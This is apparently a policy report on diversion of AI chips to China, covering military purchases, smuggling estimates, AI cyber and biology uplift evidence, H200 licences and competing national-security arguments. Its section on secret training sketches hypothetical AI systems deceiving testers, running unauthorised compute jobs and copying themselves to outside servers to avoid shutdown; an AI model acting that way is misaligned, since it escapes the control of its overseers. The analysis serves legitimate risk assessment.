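The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes how WireScreen, a business-intelligence firm, analysed more than 3,800 military tenders. Between 2019 and 2025, units and academies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) asked for specific chip models 540 times, and nearly half of the requests were for Nvidia's A100 or A800. Thubron's *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* says the buyers included groups working on simulations of nuclear explosions, war games, cyber operations and weapons research. John Costello, who wrote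 the WireScreen report, said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military.

The tenders are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weaker evidence of diversion, because some of the requests may have failed. Some buyers may also have obtained their chips before BIS restricted them. The records begin three years before the first chip controls, and Nvidia could sell the A800, a version of the A100 it designed for China, to Chinese buyers until the 2023 rule took effect.

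Other records describe completed purchases. According to Techzine's *Supermicro servers in the hands of Chinese universities*, the Harbin Institute of Technology acquired a Super Micro system with eight A100s for research into missiles, satellites and robotics, and Beihang University bought a workstation with four. Both universities are on the Entity List and belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with close ties to the military. The Harbin purchase is the clearest published link between restricted chips and weapons research. It is unclear how either university got its machine, or whether the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case was involved.

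Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons, bought two H200s in October 2026 for about $123,000, as Reuters reported in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. It also signed five contracts during the year to rent H200s and other Nvidia chips from Chinese companies. The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, but it bought the two H200s for its management school. They came from a Chinese supplier and may well have entered China under one of the licences available since January, in which case the diversion happened entirely inside the country. The university posted the purchase on its own website, where BIS could have found it.

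The confirmed quantities are all small. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, in contracts that Chinese universities and research institutes signed between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 8,000 times larger. Thubron notes that Bloomberg found more than 25 Chinese universities and laboratories with military or defence-industry partners that were using or seeking older Nvidia chips. Many of those records, however, concerned a single server with eight chips or a modest amount of rented computing.

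Public records probably understate military use. C4ADS found that buyers often included restricted chips in large orders for many products, which makes the chips harder to spot, and the most sensitive buyers do not publish their names. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026), which covers some of these concealed buyers, found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won contracts since 2022 to supply blacklisted or military-linked organisations, including one PLA unit. The average contract was worth about $250,000. These records identify the winning bidder but do not confirm delivery, and not every contract included Nvidia products.

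Nvidia replies that firms can join its partner network without receiving any products from it, and that China has "millions of domestic chips, more than enough for every military use". It also argues that a few dozen second-hand chips would not power advanced military AI. Nvidia is probably right about quantity, because a few servers cannot matter much to a country that makes its own AI chips and can also buy American ones under licence. But military buyers still ask for Nvidia models by name, even though Beijing has pushed Chinese companies towards domestic alternatives. They presumably find Nvidia's chips better or easier to use for some work. Analysts cited by Thubron say that one laboratory's worth of chips is enough to adapt an open-weight model for military research. A missile laboratory with eight A100s could do that, though it could probably do much the same with Chinese chips and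 more effort.

Two other cases often come up in this argument, but neither involves diverted AI chips. Cadence Design Systems, an American company, admitted in a plea agreement that its employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese university, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. The US government believes that the university uses American technology to build supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions. Even if the university gained a good deal from the transfer, China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so more computing power would help China refine or maintain them rather than acquire them.

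The other case is Russia. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72% of them American, including parts in cruise missiles that have killed civilians. This is much stronger evidence of harm than anything in the Chinese records, because investigators took the components out of the weapons. But these are mostly cheap, ordinary chips of the kind also used in cars and washing machines. Their presence in missiles shows that export controls can fail with deadly results, but it isn't evidence of how smuggled H100s are being used.

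Evidence on surveillance is thinner still. Gerut reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has warned that China is using smuggled American components to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and run AI surveillance. In describing the warning, she does not identify any surveillance system that depends on them. Systems that recognise faces or search messages mostly run trained models, which does not require a huge cluster, so a government with domestic chips could build them without smuggled ones. Smuggled chips might let it process footage from more cameras at lower cost.

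### Cyber operations on private chips

A model that runs on its user's own chips can help with a cyberattack without a provider noticing and cutting off access. The danger depends on how capable models are, and AISI found rapid progress in its 2026 tests.

AISI builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model must complete a long chain of steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

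AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. The newer version also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that range before.

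The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones because no defenders were watching, alerts had no consequences, and AISI gave the model access at the start. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but that the tests cannot show whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of these models, so someone with hidden chips would have to steal the weights or use an open-weight model. AISI therefore also measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the ranges, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had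 lagged by six to ten months. AISI trusts the range results less because it has only a few ranges and a model may stall for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of hacking.

If open-weight models had continued to lag by four to seven months, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against that extrapolation because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. The results for Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, seem to justify that warning. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. K3 helped with offensive work without refusing, so its limits came from a lack of ability rather than from safeguards.

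Open-weight attacks also need little computing power. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a range. At the developers' advertised prices, that many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A successful attack could cost more, because GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through "The Last Ones" and V4-Pro did worse. Still, a criminal group could make an attempt with one legally bought server rather than a warehouse of smuggled H100s, and its main reason to hide the server would be to avoid the police.

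A state's hackers already have trained staff and their own computers, which no American provider can monitor. More chips, whether smuggled, licensed or made at home, would let them run more copies of a model and attack more targets at once. Hidden chips would matter most if a state or criminal group stole the weights of a model like Mythos Preview, because a private cluster would let the thieves run it with less risk of discovery than a commercial cloud. For a group without a state's resources, that cluster might be the hardest part to get.

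### Biological and chemical weapons

A small group that wanted to make a biological weapon might ask a model to explain laboratory methods or find out why an experiment had failed. Commercial providers try to detect and block such requests. Somebody running an open-weight model privately faces no such check, so the danger depends largely on how much an unrestricted model would help.

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. At random, 76 were given access to the internet but no AI models, while 77 also had access to the leading models from Anthropic,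 Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial is especially relevant to hidden compute because the models ran without their safety classifiers, which gave participants something close to what a private user would have.

Four of the 77 people with AI help completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This one-person difference is well within chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures on nearly every task, even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

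The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that about 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it would finish the core tasks, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it is compatible with a moderate one.

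The result is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Participants struggled with a task that required the models to analyse genetic sequences, because the models often made mistakes, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools make fewer. People have also become more practised at using AI. The researchers warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. No comparable trial of newer models appears to have been published, so nobody knows whether the 5.2% figure would now be 6% or 30%.

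Written tests cannot fill that gap. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. But models were already beating experts on some such tests before the trial, and the novices who used them still mostly failed. A beginner may follow a wrong answer that an expert can recognise and correct by asking a better question. A state weapons programme with trained biologists might therefore gain more from AI than the novices did, but the trial did not examine this.

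The trial also left out some obstacles that a real group would face. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one continuous project. The trial did not cover chemical weapons, so its result should not be applied to them.

The number of smuggled chips in the world hardly matters for a group of this kind. The group could get answers to all its questions from a model running on one server, which it could buy or rent without breaking export law. The danger depends much more on which models developers publish and who can obtain the materials. Chip controls could still slow the training of better open-weight models, but they would do little to stop a small group from running one that was already available.

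### Secret training and systems nobody can stop

The fourth danger could come from the AI system itself as well as from the person using it. A developer might hide a training run to get around a treaty limit, a licensing rule or a compulsory safety test. If the model deceived its testers or tried to gain control of other computers, only the people who had decided to hide the project would know. They might have strong reasons to continue, and they could not ask outside experts for help without revealing what they had done. Other governments could not prepare for a capability they did not know existed.

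A government that secretly trained a powerful model would still want to keep control of it and might test it thoroughly, but nobody outside would be there to notice what its own staff had missed. Only states and very large companies have enough chips to train a frontier model in secret, though a smaller developer might secretly train a less advanced model that was still dangerous.

A lawful laboratory can also lose track of its own computing. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) considers companies in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, do much of the development of new AI. Two of the four minimum safeguards it proposes are that developers should still understand the details of training and testing that matter for safety, and that they should have tools to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power. An agent that started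 an unauthorised job on its developer's chips would create a small amount of dark compute inside a registered building.

A system could become hard to shut down in two ways. In the simpler one, a person runs it and refuses to stop. Officials can usually deal with that by cutting the machine's power, which is difficult only if they don't know where the machine is. In the second, an AI agent copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps itself running. It would first have to obtain its own weights. It would then need computers to run on, money or stolen access to use them, and enough spare copies to survive if somebody found one. Failure at any of these steps would end the attempt or leave a copy that could not run.

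Agents are getting better at the long computing tasks this would involve. AISI calculates, from measurements by the research non-profit METR, that the length of software tasks leading models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. That trend makes the scenario more plausible over time, but controlled software tests do not show that an agent could get money and computers and go unnoticed for months.

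Smuggled chips would be an odd hiding place for such an agent, because they are expensive and whoever bought them is likely to notice if something else is using them. An agent would probably do better on servers rented from ordinary cloud companies, which are far more numerous and where one more customer attracts little attention. Hidden chips would help it mainly if their holder wanted to protect it or did not care who was paying. The customer checks that the November rule encourages may therefore be more useful against this danger than a search for smuggled servers, although BIS designed them to keep out Chinese companies.

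### Misuse on lawful computers

Most known misuse of AI has happened on ordinary commercial services, and the agents that attacked real computer systems in 2026 belonged to lawful laboratories. Smuggled chips had no known part in either. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that governments are searching warehouses in Malaysia when the danger is in well-known data centres in the United States.

This is a strong argument about priorities. The most capable models run in those data centres, and an accident with one of them could do more damage than anything a few hundred hidden H100s can currently support. Monitoring did not prevent the incidents. A government with enough inspectors for only one of the two problems would do well to start with the laboratories.

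However, known cases of misuse are a biased sample. Providers find misuse by checking the records of their own services, but nobody checks the records of a private server. Even if half of all misuse took place on private machines, most published cases would still come from commercial services. The bias is limited because the victim of a cyberattack may notice it wherever the model ran. Large numbers of AI-driven attacks from private clusters would probably have left traces by now, so such attacks are likely to be less common than the worst fears suggest, but their number could still be well above zero.

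The laboratory incidents also show why monitoring is useful. A laboratory that discovers its agents have attacked somebody can examine its logs, stop the agents, warn the victim and change its safeguards. If the same thing happened on hidden chips, the victim would see an attack from an unfamiliar address, and whoever held the chips would have a strong reason not to tell anyone.

No government, prosecutor or researcher appears to have publicly traced a specific dangerous capability to diverted AI chips. The closest military case is the Harbin server, but its origin is unknown and nobody has published what the university achieved with it. The closest cyber cases are DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3. AISI tested both for offensive ability, and Will DePue found traces of Blackwell chips in both, but those traces do not show that anyone had diverted the chips. Both models are now public,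 so anyone with suitable hardware can use them, wherever the original chips came from.

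## Is diversion a national security problem?

Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Nvidia and its critics now agree that smugglers are taking its chips to China, but they disagree about what should follow. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that national security "was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). People may agree with Scott for either of two different reasons.

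American politicians who call diversion a national security problem mostly argue that diverted chips strengthen a competitor, chiefly China, and shrink the American lead in AI. Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties, such as Baker and colleagues, are closer to a second argument, that powerful AI built where nobody can inspect it endangers everyone, whoever builds it.

### The premises

The rivalry argument has four premises:

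1. A country's supply of advanced chips limits how capable its AI can be and how widely it can use it.
2. China would use additional AI capability in ways that harm American security.
3. Diverted chips add enough to China's supply to change what it can do.
4. Preventing diversion does the United States more good than harm.

The oversight argument has a parallel set:

1. Nobody can build dangerously powerful AI without a large number of chips.
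2. People with hidden chips would build or run such systems without outside checks.
3. At least one holder has, or could soon have, enough hidden chips to do so.
4. Preventing diversion reduces the amount of dangerous AI development that happens out of sight.

The two sets differ in what they count. For the rivalry argument, a thousand small Chinese buyers matter as much as one large buyer with the same total, because both add to China's supply. For the oversight argument, it matters a great deal whether the chips are in one place and under one person's control. The arguments also give different answers in particular cases:

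| Case | Rivalry argument | Oversight argument |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers supply Blackwells to a Chinese developer | A problem | A problem |
| Nvidia sells H200s to a named Chinese company under licence | A problem | Less of a problem than smuggling |
| China declares a large cluster of Huawei chips and admits inspectors | A problem | Little or no problem |
| An American laboratory secretly trains a powerful model | No problem | A problem |

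Scott told Huang that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Under the rivalry argument, he is right to make no exception for licensed chips, because an H200 works equally well with or without a licence.

### The H200 licences

Lawful sales to China are the main case where the two arguments conflict. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow Nvidia to sell H200s there, and BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) sets out the terms. Sales of each type of chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. Exporters must certify that the shipments will not delay American orders and that military-linked or blacklisted organisations will not get access. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they go to China. Testing brings the chips from Taiwan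 into the United States, where the government collects a 25% import tariff. This arrangement may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

CNAS calculated that the cap would let China buy computing power equal to about 890,000 H200s, more than twice what CNAS expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), published by the Council on Foreign Relations, had considered what would happen if China bought 3 million H200s in 2026. That would have given China more computing power in one year than McGuire thought its own industry could make in any year before 2028 or 2029.

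Far fewer chips have arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached China in August. Each buyer's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by November Washington had approved ten Chinese companies, and several of the large internet firms had received about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports.

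Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the company did not say how much of this came from the H200. At $22,500 per chip, the price Hao Global paid Lenovo for H100s, $2.4 billion would buy about 107,000 chips. The stock in Hong Kong would cost $13.5 billion at the same price, so Nvidia probably sold most of it in other quarters or has not yet counted it as sold. On 17 November Colette Kress, who was interim chief executive during Huang's brief absence, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

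If all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips each, the mainland would have gained about 100,000 H100e. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is 189,000 H100e. Washington has probably approved more chips than smugglers moved, but smuggling seems to have delivered more so far. The licences do not cover Blackwells, which Chinese developers want more than H200s and which made up much of the computing power smuggled in 2025. The H200 decision has therefore done little to make smuggling less important, though it could do more if Nvidia resumed shipments and Beijing let the chips in.

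The oversight argument is that a licensed sale at least leaves a record of the buyer. CNAS doubts that the record is worth much, because the buyer can pass the chips to someone else once the chips are in China. The rule also relies on companies such as Alibaba to screen their cloud customers and report foreign users of concern, even when the Communist Party would prefer that they didn't. BIS cannot send its own inspectors into a Chinese data centre to check. Still, an inspector under a future treaty could more easily trace 10,000 chips sold to a named buyer than 10,000 shipped by a broker in unmarked boxes.

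### DeepSeek and the value of chips

People who doubt that chips limit Chinese AI very much often cite DeepSeek's models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's updated R1 model matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the training compute. If Chinese developers can make up for scarce chips with better methods, neither export controls nor smuggling should make much difference to them.

DeepSeek itself disagrees. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's main problem is the bans on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, including in its December 2025 technical paper on V3.2. DeepSeek trails its competitors, so it has some reason to blame its equipment. But if Will DePue's analysis is right, DeepSeek later used Blackwells for its V4 models, and it would have had little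 reason to seek them out if better methods were enough.

The Chinese reaction to the November rule supports the same conclusion. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*). Chinese academics said such measures would not curb the country's progress (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). Lau is probably the better witness, because his company has to buy or rent the chips.

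Better methods do not make chips less useful, because developers have mostly used efficiency gains to build better models. American companies, which have the most chips, are still buying more.

It is harder to say how far the shortage has set China back. The best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, have recently trailed the best closed models by about four months on average. But Chinese developers have been able to rent Nvidia chips abroad and get smuggled ones at home. They might have fallen further behind with no access to Nvidia's chips at all, so the short lag does not show that export controls can delay China by only a few months.

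Compute is a weaker barrier for the oversight argument because it limits who can train a new frontier model much more than it limits who can adapt a published one.

### Huawei and the size of the gap

If Huawei could supply the chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, a few hundred thousand smuggled chips would make little difference there. McGuire compares the two companies' published product plans to test whether it could. In late 2025 the best American chips had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best, and the plans implied that this would grow to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Two of the chips Huawei planned for 2026 would be less powerful than the Ascend 910C it was already selling. He thinks this is because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the machines for newer manufacturing processes and has to keep using a process that Nvidia last used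 for the A100 in 2020.

Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by making more of them. McGuire assumes that it made 400,000 AI chips in 2025 and would make a million in 2026 and two million in 2027. On those assumptions, the computing power Huawei produced would equal less than 3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 1% in 2027. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips each year, the figures would be only about 5% and 2%.

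These forecasts come from McGuire, who supports the controls. Matching Nvidia's output is also a high bar, because Nvidia supplies most of the world. China could have enough chips for its army long before Huawei caught up. CNAS adds that China could produce many more chips if it solved its shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. But McGuire's forecasts would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for Huawei to come close to Nvidia.

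Huawei's weakness as a chipmaker makes diverted chips matter more. CNAS expected Chinese factories to produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 is 480,000 H100 equivalents, and even the bottom of its range is about half the CNAS figure. The total smuggled by the end of 2025 was a large addition for Chinese developers, but it was only about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so it did not threaten the overall American lead.

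Some of Huawei's own chips may also come from diversion. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made nearly three million dies, the bare pieces of silicon that go inside packaged chips, for Huawei's Ascend chips. CNAS says that Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to order them. McGuire raises the possibility that most or even all of the Ascend 910B and 910C chips contain TSMC dies. If so, one of the largest diversions of AI hardware involved no Nvidia servers, and the usual estimates of smuggling don't include it.

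The Sophgo case is also the best public evidence that a single company can secretly obtain chips on a very large scale. But Huawei sells its chips to many customers, so the case does not show that anyone put them all into one hidden cluster. No one has established that a single user in the alleged smuggling cases received enough hardware for a frontier training run, either. The oversight argument's premise about quantity is plausible for a state or a very large company, but unproven.

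### China's objection

The Chinese government denies that its companies' use of these chips is a matter of American security. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the United States had "overstretched the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also accused it of interfering with normal trade between China and other countries. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

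This objection has some merit. BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security, but the rule covers Chinese companies whether they work on missiles or translation software. McGuire says the controls aim to stop China from developing or running AI at scale, which would affect hospitals and retailers as well as the army. BIS has exempted software that recommends products, so it apparently accepts that some large-scale uses are harmless.

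American supporters of the controls reply that nobody can separate civilian from military AI in China. CNAS cites China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages companies and the armed forces to exchange technology, and laws that require companies to help with national security. It also cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that won more than one AI-related contract from the PLA were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

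The same is largely true of the United States. CNAS notes that the Pentagon has contracts worth a total of $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An American official can accept that the two countries are alike in this and still want the American army to have the better AI. A Malaysian or Brazilian official has no obvious reason to share that preference, so the rivalry argument is a poor way to win the help of the countries where chips go missing. The oversight argument could in principle persuade all these governments, including China's.

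Beijing's own conduct weakens its complaint, because it evidently regards chip supply as a matter of national strength too. It has kept most of the licensed H200s out of the mainland to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. As for actual harm, the confirmed military purchases are small, and nobody has publicly traced a specific weapon or attack to diverted chips.

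The oversight argument applies to any holder that is free of outside checks, even one that isn't hostile. But a chip hidden from BIS may be well known to the Chinese authorities, who may or may not supervise its use effectively. Outsiders can also do some checking afterwards if the developer publishes the model's weights, as AISI did when it tested DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models. The lack of outside checks is most serious when a developer hides both its chips and its model from every government, or when a government hides them from all the others.

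### Nvidia's case for selling

Huang accepts that national security requires some limits on sales but opposes a complete ban. He told lawmakers in writing on 1 December that a ban would push China to build up its own chip industry and that the United States could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) explains that the strategy is to make foreign developers dependent on Nvidia. If they build their systems around its chips, American companies keep the revenue and Washington keeps some influence. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared this to a drug dealer getting a customer hooked. The Trump administration has made a similar case to Huang's. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in January that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

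Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied the same month that China was determined to build its own chip industry whether or not it could buy American chips, and that selling it those chips would only help it in the meantime. Both men have commercial interests, since Huang wants to sell to a market he has valued at $50 billion and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

Events since then have supported Amodei's position on dependence. When Washington offered H200s, Beijing turned most of them away. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but a year later 600,000 much better chips were waiting in Hong Kong. CNAS offered a more convincing explanation in January. It argued that informal restrictions keep up demand for Huawei's products while leaving Beijing free to let in American chips when it needs them. Amodei's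 fear that sales would give China a big boost has not come true so far, because Beijing has refused most of the chips.

These arguments do not justify smuggling, and Huang does not defend it. Someone can support lawful H200 sales and also want smugglers imprisoned without contradiction. Smuggled chips may keep some Chinese engineers using Nvidia's products, but they give Washington little influence because it cannot cut off a supply it does not control.

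Huang does dispute how much a chip designer can do to stop them. He told senators that the smuggling happened somewhere among Nvidia's "customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). It also reports that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after someone blocked some of the company's inspections of shipments. Nvidia can therefore act on at least some warning signs among its customers, even if it cannot follow every server. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add export controls.

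### The countries in between

Malaysia has the most to lose in South-East Asia from the new restrictions, according to the Malaysian bank CIMB. In the bank's worst case, reported in the Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, data centres are disrupted for six months, developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction, and growth in 2027 is 0.19 percentage points lower. Malaysia could absorb such a loss, since its economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, but data centres and cloud computing accounted for more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of that year.

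The Malaysian government seems more concerned about who makes the rules. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepts the American rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His position would largely leave Malaysia to decide on Chinese investment in its data centres. The November rule, by contrast, applies to the chips wherever they go and whoever owns the building.

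Malaysia also complains that Washington expects it to enforce rules without the necessary information. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari Abdul Ghani, the trade minister, told Parliament on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he has asked the United States for a list of importers. BIS may not have a complete list, because shipments to Malaysia did not need licences until November.

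Johari's ministry also lacks details of the data centres' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that this is understandable, because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had promised them confidentiality. Colocation companies, which provide the building and power for other firms' servers, may themselves have little idea who ultimately uses those servers.

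The government now plans a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry also intends to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially communicates its requirements. Johari has said that the disclosure rule will apply only to chips under American export controls. That suits the rivalry argument, which is about keeping American technology from China, but it leaves a gap for the oversight argument, because a large cluster of Huawei chips in Johor would not have to be declared.

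### Whether the controls create the hidden market

Critics of the controls can argue that the US created the diversion problem by imposing them, since buyers had little reason to smuggle chips they could buy legally. A more serious claim is that the controls have made AI development harder to track. Before October 2022, a Chinese company could order A100s under its own name. Some buyers now use shell companies and freight forwarders, so the seller's records list a false customer.

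Demand has also moved in response to the rules, most visibly to data centres in South-East Asia. Renting chips appeared to be lawful, which seemed to leave little reason to smuggle them, according to National Law Review. The November rule largely removes that alternative for large customers. Some will obtain licences or split their work between unconnected data centres to stay under the threshold. Others may switch to Huawei, and some will presumably turn to smugglers.

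This weakens the rivalry argument but does not defeat it. McGuire says Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue from China before the controls. Had China taken the same share of the roughly 4.5 million AI chips he estimates Nvidia made in 2025, it would have received between 900,000 and 1.1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled that year. The comparison is crude, because Nvidia's revenue includes other products and the company also sold some H20s to China lawfully. But it suggests that, even with smuggling, China got far fewer advanced chips under the controls than it would have bought without them.

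The oversight argument is weaker here. Controls can reduce the total number of chips in China while increasing the share that nobody outside the country can account for. They also encourage China to make its own chips, which never appear in American records. Whether controls reduce hidden development depends on whether the chips they keep out would have turned a harmless project into a dangerous one, and nobody has good evidence on that. Someone who cared only about oversight might prefer to sell China more chips in exchange for the right to inspect them, but the H200 rule gives Washington no such right.

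### Which premises hold

The rivalry argument is strongest on the value and quantity of the chips. Chinese executives say they need more computing power, and their domestic suppliers cannot provide enough of it. Even on low estimates, smuggling has made a real difference. It is plausible that China would use the extra capability against the United States, but the evidence is mostly Chinese policy and modest military purchases. Prosecuting smugglers probably does the United States more good than harm. This is less clear for licence requirements on whole countries, which burden governments whose help BIS needs.

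The strongest part of the oversight argument is its claim that a developer hiding from every government would face no outside checks. Its premise that dangerous AI takes many chips holds for new frontier models, but less well for systems adapted from published ones. Nobody has shown that any single holder of diverted Nvidia chips has enough to train a frontier model. The weakest premise is that preventing diversion reduces hidden development. A buyer who cannot get Nvidia chips may turn to Chinese ones that no foreign inspector can see.

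## How far AI chips resemble nuclear material

Governments have spent eighty years trying to limit who can build nuclear weapons, and supporters of tighter chip controls often take that effort as their model. The comparison involves three claims: that AI could be as destructive as nuclear weapons; that advanced chips are the scarce ingredient of powerful AI, just as fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium that explodes) is the scarce ingredient of a bomb; and that institutions like those that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons could slow the spread of chips.

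Each claim can be true without the others. An engineered virus might kill as many people as a nuclear war, but growing one requires no rare material. Only a few companies can make the most advanced jet engines, but these engines do not threaten civilisation. International inspectors have confirmed the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that governments declared, even though many of the ingredients are common industrial chemicals.

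### Who makes the comparison

The narrowest comparison comes from a 2023 CNAS study of chip smuggling, which noted that Iran and North Korea had built their nuclear programmes by smuggling dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). From this, CNAS predicted that organised networks would join the independent traders then smuggling chips as AI became more important to the Chinese state. That could happen even if AI never became as dangerous as a bomb, as long as a government wanted chips badly enough.

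*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes all three claims. Dan Hendrycks directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium", which means knowing where the chips are and keeping them from terrorists and small pariah states. For the great powers, they propose deterrence instead.

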